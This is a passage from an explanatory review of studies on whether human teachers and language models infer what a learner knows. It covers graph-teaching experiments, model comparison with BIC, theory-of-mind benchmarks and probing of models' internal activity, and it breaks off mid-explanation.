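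People who practised on congruent graphs relied more on the reward heuristic and later taught worse on incongruent ones. They were not told how their advice had turned out, so they must have responded to something in the graphs. Perhaps the heuristic sometimes picked an edge that the learner had just walked along, which is useless advice.

In the third experiment, some people did an extra task before giving each piece of practice advice. One group marked three edges the learner might not know (inference scaffolding), and another marked three edges connected to high-value nodes (reward scaffolding). Inference scaffolding improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted into test trials without the extra task. Reward scaffolding pushed people towards the reward heuristic and could lower their scores.

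This is better evidence about how people teach than a good model fit alone, because the researchers changed what people thought about and their teaching changed as predicted. But it doesn't show that people work out a posterior, because marking edges that the learner may not know also draws attention to the learner's path, which would help someone who follows a rule about unused edges.

Other teaching experiments support the same conclusion. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) found that teachers chose examples to suit what learners already knew, and adjusted their choices when learners gave feedback.

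### Scanning teachers' brains

In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the learner in teachers' brains. They used functional MRI to scan 28 people who were choosing examples to teach learners how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity.

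The model that best described the teachers' choices picks the examples most likely to make the learner believe the correct answer. Activity in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain and in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex varied with how strongly the learner should believe the correct answer after seeing the examples. These regions play specialised roles in processing social information. The teachers' predictions of how well learners would do closely matched the results of 140 other people who learned from the examples.

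So the teachers could choose good examples and predict what learners would get from them, which fits the requirement that a representation serve more than one task. The scans are harder to interpret because a learner's belief in the correct answer rises with the quality of the examples, so activity that tracked the teacher's sense of having chosen well could look much like activity that tracked the learner's belief. The correlation also doesn't show whether the activity helped determine the choice. These teachers, like those of Shafto and colleagues, had to predict what learners would come to believe, but they did not have to identify gaps in what learners already knew.

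### Twelve language models take the test

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian and colleagues repeated the first and third experiments with twelve language models. Seven came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B. The results describe models from 2025 and earlier, which newer models have since replaced.

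Each model received the graph as text that listed the edges, the reward at each node and the learner's path. One run through all the graphs counted as one simulated teacher, and the baseline experiment used about 30 to 40 runs per model. The model's earlier answers stayed in its context during a run, much as a person might remember earlier trials.

Eight of the models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so each one's runs differed mainly in the order of the graphs. Thirty runs of one language model are therefore not much like thirty people, and a narrow spread of scores is weak evidence about whether language models in general share a strategy.

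Most language-model runs scored close to the Bayes Optimal Teacher and overlapped with the better human teachers. Performance barely changed over the 40 trials. GPT-4o came closest to people in its average score and its spread. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied more than the others.

Many models also tended to score low on the same graphs as people did. Across the 20 graphs, seven models' average scores correlated with people's at about 0.76 to 0.89. Two others had correlations of about 0.46 to 0.56, and the correlations for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick were not statistically significant. Harootonian and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the models respond to the same features of the problem as people do.

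The correlation does not show that they respond by mentalising. A teacher who calculates like the Bayes Optimal Teacher but sometimes makes mistakes would do worse on some graphs than others, because a mistake does less harm where the second-best edge is nearly as good as the best. A heuristic would also do badly on particular graphs, so either could produce a pattern like the one people show.

### The rival explanations

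The researchers fitted eight models of teaching to each simulated teacher's choices to find out which strategy that teacher followed. The table shows how the models differ, using the small graph as an example. In this example, the learner has taken S-A-C, and E is now worth 7.

| Model of teaching | How it values an edge | Uses the learner's path? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes Optimal Teacher | Expected gain, assuming the learner took the best path it knew | Yes | A-D |
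| No inverse planning | Expected gain, assuming only that the learner knew the path it took | Yes | B-E or S-B |
| Prior only | Expected gain, with every state of knowledge equally likely | No | B-E or S-B |
| Reward heuristic | Total reward at the edge's two ends | No | B-E |
| Depth heuristic | How low the edge is in the graph | No | A-C, A-D or B-E |
| Reward and depth | A weighted sum of the two | No | B-E, if both weights are positive |
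| Q-values | The most reward available from taking the edge onwards | No | B-E or S-B |
| Path average | Average reward of all complete paths through the edge | No | B-E or S-B |

The second and third models are Bayesian teachers with weaker inference. The last two leave out the learner and treat the task as a puzzle about the graph. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of assuming that the learner chose sensibly. With E at 7, the Bayes Optimal Teacher's expected gain is 2 from A-D and 5/3 from B-E. Without inverse planning, the teacher gives some probability to the learner already knowing A-D, so its expected gain is only 3/4 from A-D and 1 from B-E.

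People and language models don't always choose the edge they value most. Each model of teaching therefore allows for slips, as Baker and colleagues' planning model does, by making the probability of choosing an edge proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$. The researchers chose the $\beta$ that made each simulated teacher's actual choices as probable as possible.

They then compared the models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978:

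$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, $k$ is the number of free parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of all the choices under the best-fitting parameters. A lower score is better. The first term penalises flexibility, since a model with more parameters can fit more patterns by chance. With 40 choices, each parameter adds $\ln 40$, or about 3.7 points, to the score. If two models seemed equally plausible beforehand, a 10-point difference corresponds to odds of roughly 150 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower score.

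Seven of the eight models use one set of values and fit only $\beta$, so their penalty is the same. The combined reward-and-depth model also fits a second weight, so its penalty is larger. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how much probability each model assigned to the observed choices.

The Bayes Optimal Teacher fit most of the language models best. Even the lower-scoring runs matched the heuristics less often than people did. The exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose runs were split among several strategies, as people's were.

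### Why a high score and a good fit are nearly the same result

The Teaching Score uses the Bayes Optimal Teacher's own utilities, and so does the fit. Taking the logarithm of the choice probabilities over all trials $t$ makes the connection visible:

$$\ln L = \beta \sum_t U_t(e_t) - \sum_t \ln \sum_{e} \exp(\beta\,U_t(e))$$

The second sum comes from making the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every edge the teacher could have revealed, so it doesn't depend on the teacher's choices. For a given $\beta$, those choices affect the fit only through the first sum, which adds up their expected gains. The Teaching Score averages the same gains after dividing each by the best gain available on its trial. If the best available gain were the same on every graph, a teacher with a higher score would always fit the Bayes Optimal Teacher better.

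Any method that finds the best edge will therefore earn both a high score and a good fit. The lookup table for the ten-node layout would fit the Bayes Optimal Teacher as well as any method could.

Comparing the Bayes Optimal Teacher with its rivals adds information because it shows that the reward heuristic and the other rival models predicted the choices less well. But a win is less informative among low-scoring runs. If a run's mistakes follow none of the eight models, the Bayes Optimal Teacher can still win with a low $\beta$ because the run chose good edges slightly more often than bad ones.

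### A rule that was not in the comparison

BIC can rank only the models that a researcher supplies. Only two of the eight models use the learner's path, and both are Bayesian. None is a heuristic that uses the path, such as revealing whichever unused edge from a visited node leads to the largest reward.

Suppose a teacher follows this rule on four versions of the small graph, with E at 3, 5, 7 and 10, and sees each version ten times. The learner always takes S-A-C, so the teacher always reveals A-D. That is the best advice in the first three versions and earns three quarters of the best expected gain in the fourth. The teacher's average score is 0.94. With $\beta$ at or above zero, the models fit its 40 choices as follows:

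| Model of teaching | BIC |
|---|---|
| Bayes Optimal Teacher | 69 |
| Depth heuristic | 92 |
| Reward and depth | 95 |
| No inverse planning | 119 |
| Reward heuristic | 122 |
| Prior only, Q-values or path average | 132 |
| The path-based rule itself | 4 |

The path-based rule ranks above the Bayes Optimal Teacher in the table. Without the rule, the Bayes Optimal Teacher would lead its nearest rival by 23 points, which corresponds to odds of about 100,000 to 1, even though this teacher never estimates what the learner knows.

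This does not show that the language models followed such a rule. The experiment's graphs are larger, and the rule may fail more often on them. To find out, a researcher could add the rule to the comparison and look at the trials where it disagrees with the Bayes Optimal Teacher. The human results have the same uncertainty, because a person who used this rule might also be classified as a mentaliser.

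### What the prompts gave away

The instructions told the language models to assume that the learner had taken the best path it could, which is the main premise of inverse planning. They also included four examples of good advice, starting with the learner who walked 0-1-5-8 and needed edge 5-7. The path-based rule picks a recommended edge in all four, but in two of them that edge ties with one the instructions don't recommend.

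The reward heuristic also picks a recommended edge in all four examples, again with two ties. A language model copying the examples could therefore have arrived at either rule. Since the reward heuristic fitted most of the models poorly, they were probably not just looking for the two largest adjacent numbers. But the examples give no reason to prefer full Bayesian inference to a rule about the path.

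Some of the models' replies included an explanation before the final choice, which might have offered a clue to how the models chose their advice. But the researchers' program extracted only the last edge named, and the paper reports no analysis of the explanations. A reply arguing that the learner would have taken 5-7 if it had known about that edge would show that the model could produce the relevant inference, but would not prove that the inference determined the advice.

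### Marking the right edges without teaching better

In the second experiment with language models, each simulated teacher completed 15 practice trials and five test trials. Half practised on congruent graphs and half on incongruent ones. Within each half, a third had no scaffolding, a third had inference scaffolding and a third reward scaffolding. Each model had about 20 to 30 runs for each of the six combinations. All the test graphs were incongruent, and none came with an extra task.

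| Practice condition | People at test | Language models at test |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffolding | Worse after congruent graphs than after incongruent ones | No consistent difference between the two |
| Inference scaffolding | Better than without scaffolding | Little consistent improvement |
| Reward scaffolding | More reliance on the reward heuristic, sometimes with lower scores | Lower scores for several models |

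The language models mostly did the extra tasks well. With inference scaffolding, they tended to mark the edges that were most likely to be unknown according to the Bayes Optimal Teacher. But doing these tasks did not reliably improve their advice, and some models taught worse even on practice trials where they gave advice right after marking the edges.

A teacher who has found the unknown edges still has to work out which one would help most. On the small graph with E at 5, the learner who took S-A-C certainly doesn't know A-D and probably doesn't know S-B or B-E. A teacher who marks these three has done the extra task perfectly, but revealing one of them at random gives an expected Teaching Score of only 2/3.

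Harootonian and colleagues suggest that a language model may treat the marking as a separate instruction to follow, whereas for people it reduces the effort of working out what the learner knows. Another possibility is that inference scaffolding could do little to improve the models' teaching, because many of them already taught nearly as well as the Bayes Optimal Teacher. A model that already used an estimate of the learner's knowledge would gain nothing from writing it down.

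The failure to improve therefore doesn't show that the models lacked such an estimate or ignored it. The paper compares average performance, but checking whether individual errors match would be more informative. If a model wrongly marked A-D as known and then failed to reveal it, the two mistakes might have a common source.

The inference-scaffolding prompt also gave the reasoning, for example that a learner who had known a better last step would have taken it. Correct marking may partly reflect this explanation, so it is weaker evidence of spontaneous mentalising than it first appears.

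The worked example in the prompt for reward scaffolding, as printed in the paper's appendix, contradicts its own instruction. It asks for the three edges connected to the highest-value nodes and gives 4-8, 2-5 and 0-3 as the answer. These edges have total rewards of 2, 4 and 3, while three others on the same graph each have a total of 5. The answer is identical to the one for a similar example under inference scaffolding, and in both examples the learner takes a step, 4-6, that the graph doesn't contain. Most of the models still marked high-reward edges, so they seem to have followed the instruction rather than the example. But a contradictory example in the conversation could have harmed their later teaching, which makes the lower scores after reward scaffolding hard to interpret.

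On the test trials, the Bayes Optimal Teacher still fitted better than the reward heuristic across models and conditions, though reward scaffolding narrowed the gap for some models. Each simulated teacher made only five test choices, so this comparison is weak evidence about any single run.

### Does mentalising cost a language model less?

Harootonian and colleagues propose that people and language models differ because reasoning takes them different amounts of effort. Working out what someone else knows is effortful for people, so they often settle for a heuristic that works well enough. Effort may not constrain a language model in the same way, particularly if its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps. If so, limiting the model's time or the length of its answers should push it towards simpler rules.

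The part of this explanation about humans has some independent support. In the simulations by Quillien and Taylor-Davies, even observers with more sophisticated strategies avoided representing beliefs unless they needed to.

The part of the explanation about language models is less secure. Even at high reasoning effort, o3-mini's runs divided among several strategies, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, performed at about the human level. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison can't refute the explanation, but it offers little support for it. Using little computation is also just as consistent with amortised inference.

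### The best case for mentalising

The Bayes Optimal Teacher's success did not depend on a flexible prior. The researchers assumed that every state of knowledge was equally likely and fitted only $\beta$, so they could not adjust the prior to fit the data, a practice Bowers and Davis criticise. The model also outperformed a Bayesian teacher that was identical except that it did not assume the learner took the best path it knew. Most of the language models therefore gave advice that reflected the paths the learner had passed up as well as the one it took.

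They received no feedback and did not improve over the 40 trials, so they did not learn the strategy by trial and error during the experiment. When asked, they could also identify edges that the learner probably didn't know. Estimating what the learner doesn't know would explain both abilities.

A sceptic can still explain the advice by a path-based rule and the marking by the instructions. The paper also warns that a learned mapping could imitate optimal teaching. But a teacher could naturally arrive at the path-based rule by thinking that the learner would have taken A-D if it had known about it, which is already a simple inference about knowledge. This inference identifies one certain gap without weighing the three states of knowledge that remain possible, and it would be enough for good advice on many graphs. The choices of the better language models fit this modest mentalising at least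 as well as they fit a calculation over all 131,072 states.

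## Behavioural tests that separate a model of the other agent from a shortcut

A shortcut is a regularity in the task that gives the right answer without tracking what the learner knows. To tell a teacher who infers what the learner lacks from one who follows a rule about unused edges, a researcher needs cases where the shortcut fails. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes two criteria for a valid test of theory of mind, which Quesque and Rossetti formalised in 2020. The task must require people to distinguish the other agent's mental state from their own knowledge, and the researcher must rule out simpler explanations of success, such as keyword matching.

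The graph task meets the first criterion, because the teacher knows every edge and the learner doesn't. Ruling out simpler processes is much harder. Harootonian and colleagues suggest testing with graphs on which shortcuts fail, with learners who plan in unfamiliar ways, and under limits on computation, but they did not run these tests.

### Cases built so that known rules fail

On the small graph with E at 5, the reward heuristic fails after the path S-A-C. The unused-edge rule, which reveals the unused edge leading from a visited node to the largest reward, still picks the best advice, A-D. Moving four of E's five points to B breaks this rule. The path S-B-E is still worth 5, so the possible states of knowledge, the expected gains and the best advice stay the same. But the rule now picks S-B, because B is worth 4 and D only 3, and earns half of the best expected gain.

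A teacher who works out what the learner knows should reveal A-D in both versions, but so would a teacher who looks for the edge that most improves the path the learner took. Raising E to 10 in the original graph would distinguish these two teachers, but some other shortcut might still pass that test. Tests like these can only rule out shortcuts the researcher has thought of.

Tomer Ullman applied the same idea to language models in 2023, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one standard test, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and so believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief to the character. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports later work that traced many such errors to gaps in the models' world knowledge. Spelling out the implications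 of a change, such as being able to see through the bag, fixed many of the errors. A model can therefore fail an altered test even if it has no particular difficulty with beliefs.

Newer models could have seen Ullman's stories in training, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new ones based on seven alterations. A Claude model that reasoned before answering scored 10 points out of 14, and GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored between 9 and 9.5. Most of the lost points came from two alterations. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. On returning, Adu should see that the flower is gone, but Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look for it on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models struggle to picture the scene,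 but Claude's explanation suggests at least as strongly that it was following a memorised pattern.

### Belief questions that resist shortcuts

A shortcut can answer some questions about nested beliefs, even though they look harder to answer that way. For example, suppose the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake went.

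You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, devised a measure of how many layers such a question really tests. They break the question into shorter ones, beginning with where Amy thinks the cake is and where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. For each, they find the latest event that settles the answer. The question's effective order is the number of different events:

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

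Here $k$ is the number of people in the chain, and $s_j$ is the event that determines the answer to the question about the first $j$ of them. If all four people in a chain watched the last move together, $k$ is 4 but $r$ is 1.

In 85% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. Only 2.5% had an effective order of four. You et al. therefore wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and 800 controls that can be answered in simpler ways. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended thinking.

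| Order of question | Average of the four models | GPT-6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 92.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 36.0% | 11.7% |

The 20 people tested could not reread the stories, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. But their scores do show that someone can fail these questions and still have a theory of mind. The same people answered 41.7% of the fourth-order controls correctly.

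The models' scores also depended heavily on how they were tested. Extended thinking raised their fourth-order average to 60.5%. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose from seven options, its score on the narrative questions and controls rose from 34% to 92%, while GPT-6 Sol barely improved. The options may have let Claude eliminate wrong answers, but such a large jump could also mean that the open format understated its ability.

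A question with full effective order can still have a shortcut if the right answer happens to match the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. You et al. scored these questions separately from the rest for two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On questions of second order and above, Gemma answered 64% of the shortcut-solvable ones correctly and Qwen 56%, but both answered 10% of the shortcut-resistant ones correctly.

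To find out what the two models relied on, the researchers stopped them from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settled only a shorter question lowered it by 0.5 nats or less. When a model wrongly gave the answer to a shorter question, it usually relied most on the paragraph that settled that question and hardly at all on the deciding paragraph.

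The correct answers are harder to interpret, because a model could find the deciding event without representing each person's belief in turn. You et al. also copied internal activity from one run to another and found that information about each person went straight from that person's name to the end of the prompt, not through the other names. They caution that this doesn't rule out nested representations along the way.

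### Learners and opponents who plan differently

A teacher with a model of the learner should change its advice if the learner plans in an unusual way. Suppose E is worth 10, and the teacher is told that this learner looks only one step ahead and always moves to the most valuable node it can reach next. From S it will choose A, worth 1, over B, worth 0, whatever lies beyond B. Seeing it take the path S-A-C therefore gives the teacher no evidence about whether it knows S-B or B-E, and the probability that it lacks each one is 1/2 instead of 2/3. Revealing either edge would be useless, because the learner would still go to A. The best advice changes from B-E (or S-B) to A-D.

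A teacher using the reward heuristic would still reveal B-E, and so might a teacher with a mapping learned only from far-sighted learners. The unused-edge rule picks A-D for both learners, so it would pass if the researcher tested only the short-sighted one. A mapping trained on both kinds of learner would pass the whole test. A test of a language model therefore needs a learner whose way of planning is unusual enough that the training data is unlikely to have covered it.

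Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned at three different depths. People and DeepSeek did worse against deeper opponents. GPT-5's scores rose with the opponent's depth and were higher than people's at every depth. A cognitive model fitted to the choices suggested that GPT-5 most often reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, which is the right depth for beating it. For people, the evidence of this was clear only against the simplest opponent.

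However, GPT-5's prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. Each GPT-5 run also faced only one opponent, and the researchers combined three runs into one "participant", so no run had to detect a change of opponent. A system good at spotting patterns could also beat a fixed algorithm without modelling how the algorithm chooses its moves.

Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Simple learning from rewards fit DeepSeek's play with an ordinary prompt better than the other explanations they tested. But when they simulated a player who learned this way, it worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. The best-fitting explanation can still be a poor one, so model fit needs further checks.

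When the prompt asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing, its play best fitted a model of a player who anticipates how the employer will react, but its predictions were right less often than chance.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that near-optimal performance is only weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because a very different process can achieve it. Someone could learn a separate look-up table for each combination of prior and evidence by trial and error, as *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) explains. Maloney and Mamassian therefore propose a transfer test, which changes one component and checks whether behaviour adjusts at once. A Bayesian can immediately combine a familiar prior with a new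 kind of evidence, but someone with a look-up table needs feedback on the new combination.

On the small graph, changing only the rewards, only the evidence or only the prior can change the best advice. The table's baseline is a prior of 1/2 for each edge, the path S-A-C and a reward of 5 at E.

| What changes | Best advice | Reward heuristic | Unused-edge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A-D | B-E | A-D |
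| E rises to 10 | B-E or S-B | B-E | A-D |
| The learner takes S-A-D | B-E or S-B | B-E | A-C |
| Nine learners in ten know S-B | B-E | B-E | A-D |

The unused-edge rule gets all three changed cases wrong. The reward heuristic gets them all right, but only because it always picks B-E. A researcher therefore has to check that the advice changes, not just that it is right after the change. Even then, a mapping trained on many priors, paths and rewards could adjust immediately. The transfer test can rule out a look-up table for familiar combinations, but not amortised inference in general. (The goggles test uses similar logic, by changing only the ape's own experience.)

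People's results on transfer tests are mixed. Kiryakova and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Sato and Kording in which people immediately changed how much they relied on a familiar cue when it came with a newly learned prior. Kiryakova and colleagues then tried a more complex task, in which 26 people looked for a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots scattered around the octopus gave a clue to its position. There were two kinds of octopus, which hid around different points, and one kept to a narrower range than the other. An ideal observer would combine the centre of the dots with the centre of the range, giving the dots a weight of

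$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_d^2/8}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the hiding places and $\sigma_d$ the spread of the dots. For the narrow range, $\sigma_p$ was 1% of the screen's width. After three blocks of practice, the researchers introduced dots with a spread of 6%, where the widest so far had been 3%. The ideal weight for the new dots was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the 3% dots, but people did not rely on them significantly less. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one range was wider than the other. This time people did rely less on the new dots, though still far more than they should have. Failing a transfer test may therefore mean only that someone hasn't learned the prior well enough to use it.

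In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open language models stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The researchers varied the first character's evidence by making that character present or absent during the move. They also varied which location the story mentioned first and which last, so a model could not succeed just by repeating one or the other. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations as the next word.

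The character's absence significantly shifted the probabilities of 14 models (34%), always in the right direction. The best models chose correctly 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. A model could pass by associating words for leaving with the object's original location, without tracking any belief.

To see how far such word statistics could explain human answers, Trott and colleagues tested 41 models. For every model, knowing whether the character was present still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the model's own probabilities, so the statistics these models had learned do not fully explain the human results. They might explain a smaller effect, in which both people and models attributed false beliefs more often when a sentence said what John "thinks" than when it said where he looks. But the models came from older families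 such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and larger ones tended to do better, so a better model of text might explain more of the human results.

### Asking several questions about one learner

A teacher with a single estimate of what the learner knows should be able to use it to answer different questions. Suppose the learner takes S-A-C, E is worth 10 and the prior is 1/2 for each edge. A researcher could ask:

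1. Which edges does the learner lack? It certainly lacks A-D, and it lacks S-B and B-E with a probability of 2/3 each.
2. What will it do next if it hears about S-B? With a probability of 1/3, it already knows B-E and will go to E. Otherwise it will take S-A-C again.
3. Which edge should the teacher reveal? S-B or B-E, because a 1/3 chance of gaining 8 is worth more than a certain gain of 2 from A-D.

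These answers constrain one another even when they are wrong. A teacher who thinks the learner lacks S-B and B-E with a probability of 0.9 each should expect it to reach E only one time in ten after hearing about S-B, and should therefore reveal A-D. Separate shortcuts could give coherent answers by getting every question right, but their mistakes would not be expected to match, so matching mistakes are better evidence of a shared estimate. A language model might also match its answers by rereading its earlier ones, so the researcher should ask each question in a new conversation.

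In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o's coherence with two sets of logically equivalent stories. In one set, a character chooses between a nearby box and a basket across the room, each containing apples, oranges or both. In the other, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. They had GPT-4o predict the character's choice for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

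In both sets, its predictions best matched a model that takes account of costs, beliefs and desires. But the correlation between its predictions in the two sets was only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from actions instead, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's inferences were consistent with its own predictions of how people act. They used Bayes' rule to work out what it should infer from an action, given those predictions. Its actual inferences were often different. It also fell short on a looser test, which required only that the mental states it inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining.

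A system can pass these tests without reasoning as people do, which is an advantage. But the paper gives no human scores for consistency, and someone might reasonably mind a long wait for a film more than a 50-step walk. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in November 2024, is also an old model.

### Limiting computation

A time limit should hurt the performance of a teacher who works through hypotheses, but have little effect on one who uses a simple heuristic or a trained mapping.

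Comparisons of language models with and without extended thinking come close to this test. Without extended thinking, Claude's score on the 14 altered stories fell from 10 points to 7, and the four newer models did much worse on fourth-order questions. This suggests that the models work out part of the answer when asked, instead of relying entirely on a mapping learned in training. But they could be using the extra steps to apply a rule more carefully. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

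A tight limit could also harm teaching for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as leaving too little room to compare the paths in the graph. A researcher could check for this by imposing the same limit on a puzzle about the graph that involves no learner. Sensitivity to such limits, like order and frequency effects, is better evidence of when a system computes its answers than of what it represents.

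### Removing the model of the learner

A more direct test is to remove a teacher's model of the learner and see whether its teaching gets worse. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, could do this because they had designed the learner model themselves. Their teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote short instructions to help DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tasks such as restocking an inventory in a limited number of actions. The teacher recorded what its student did, along with hypotheses about why it failed, and tested those hypotheses by varying task size. It added an instruction to the student's library only if the instruction improved the student's success on practice tasks.

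Across four runs, the student succeeded at 86.5% of new tasks with a teacher that modelled the student, 81.0% with a teacher that had the same kinds of evidence but no such model, and 75.0% with no teaching. Liu and Wu then removed the teacher's hypotheses about why the student failed. Success fell from 87.5% to 83.3%, and the teacher's Brier score for predicting which tasks the student could do rose from 0.041 to 0.180 (lower is better). They call the differences in success only indicative because they ran the two versions separately.

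Giving the teacher a false description of the student did more damage. None of the 48 new instructions passed the practice test, whether the description greatly overstated or greatly understated the student's ability. The instructions also seemed to suit the student they were written for. DeepSeek succeeded at 93.3% of tasks with instructions written for it and 83.3% with those written for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini also did slightly better with its own, so DeepSeek's instructions were not better for both models.

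Liu and Wu built a model of the learner into the teacher, so these results show that such a model can help a teacher, but they don't show that teachers form one on their own. To run the same test on an ordinary language model, a researcher would first have to find where, if anywhere, its internal activity represents what the learner knows.

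## What the internal workings of language models show

Researchers look for representations of other agents' knowledge inside a language model with two main tools, probes and interventions.

### Probes and interventions

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from these numbers. To build one for the small graph, a researcher would run a model on many teaching problems, record its activity $x$ on each, and label each problem 1 if the learner knows A-D and 0 if not. The usual probe is then

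$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels of new problems well, the activity carries information about whether the learner knows A-D.

But the model may never use that information, just as a teacher who follows the reward heuristic can remember the learner's path without letting it affect the advice.

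Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its internal activity while keeping the prompt the same. They can steer the model by pushing its activity in a chosen direction, or they can run it on two prompts and copy part of the activity from one run into the other, which is called an interchange intervention. A changed answer is weak evidence, because damaging a network also changes its answers. The evidence is much stronger if the model switches to the specific answer the hypothesis predicts.

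### Early work on characters' beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement followed the story, either that the jug contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk. The researchers trained probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

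The researchers placed a probe on each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

Those heads encoded more than whether Noor saw the swap. She believes the almond statement if she saw the swap and the oat statement if she didn't, so the label depends on both whether she saw it and which milk the statement names. A linear probe can't combine two separate signals in this way, so the model's own layers must have at least partly combined them.

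Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads towards "the character believes this, but it is false". They also tested DeepSeek-7B.

| Model and steering | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, towards false belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
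| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, towards false belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering improved Mistral a great deal, but it seems mostly to have made DeepSeek favour the false-belief answer, so DeepSeek's higher score on false beliefs is misleading. The share of stories for which DeepSeek got exactly one version right rose from 46% to 61%, and a model will get exactly one version right if it gives the same answer whether or not the character saw the change.

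The direction found with these questions had some effect on other tasks. When Mistral had to predict what a character with a false belief would do, its accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer a false belief from what the character did, its accuracy rose from 22% to 38%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes for characters' beliefs did better on larger models and on models trained further after the initial text prediction. A probe on the largest model had more than 16,000 adjustable numbers, enough that it might have memorised its training examples, so the researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels. These probes performed at chance.

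They also changed the prompts in ways that should not affect anyone's beliefs, such as adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. Some of these changes made the probes less accurate, so the form of whatever the models encoded about a character's belief depended partly on the wording.

### The lookback mechanism

Neither study explained how a model gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposed a mechanism and tested it step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt says that characters know only about what they do or observe, and tells the model to answer "unknown" otherwise.

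Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. On the proposed account, the model finds the answer as follows:

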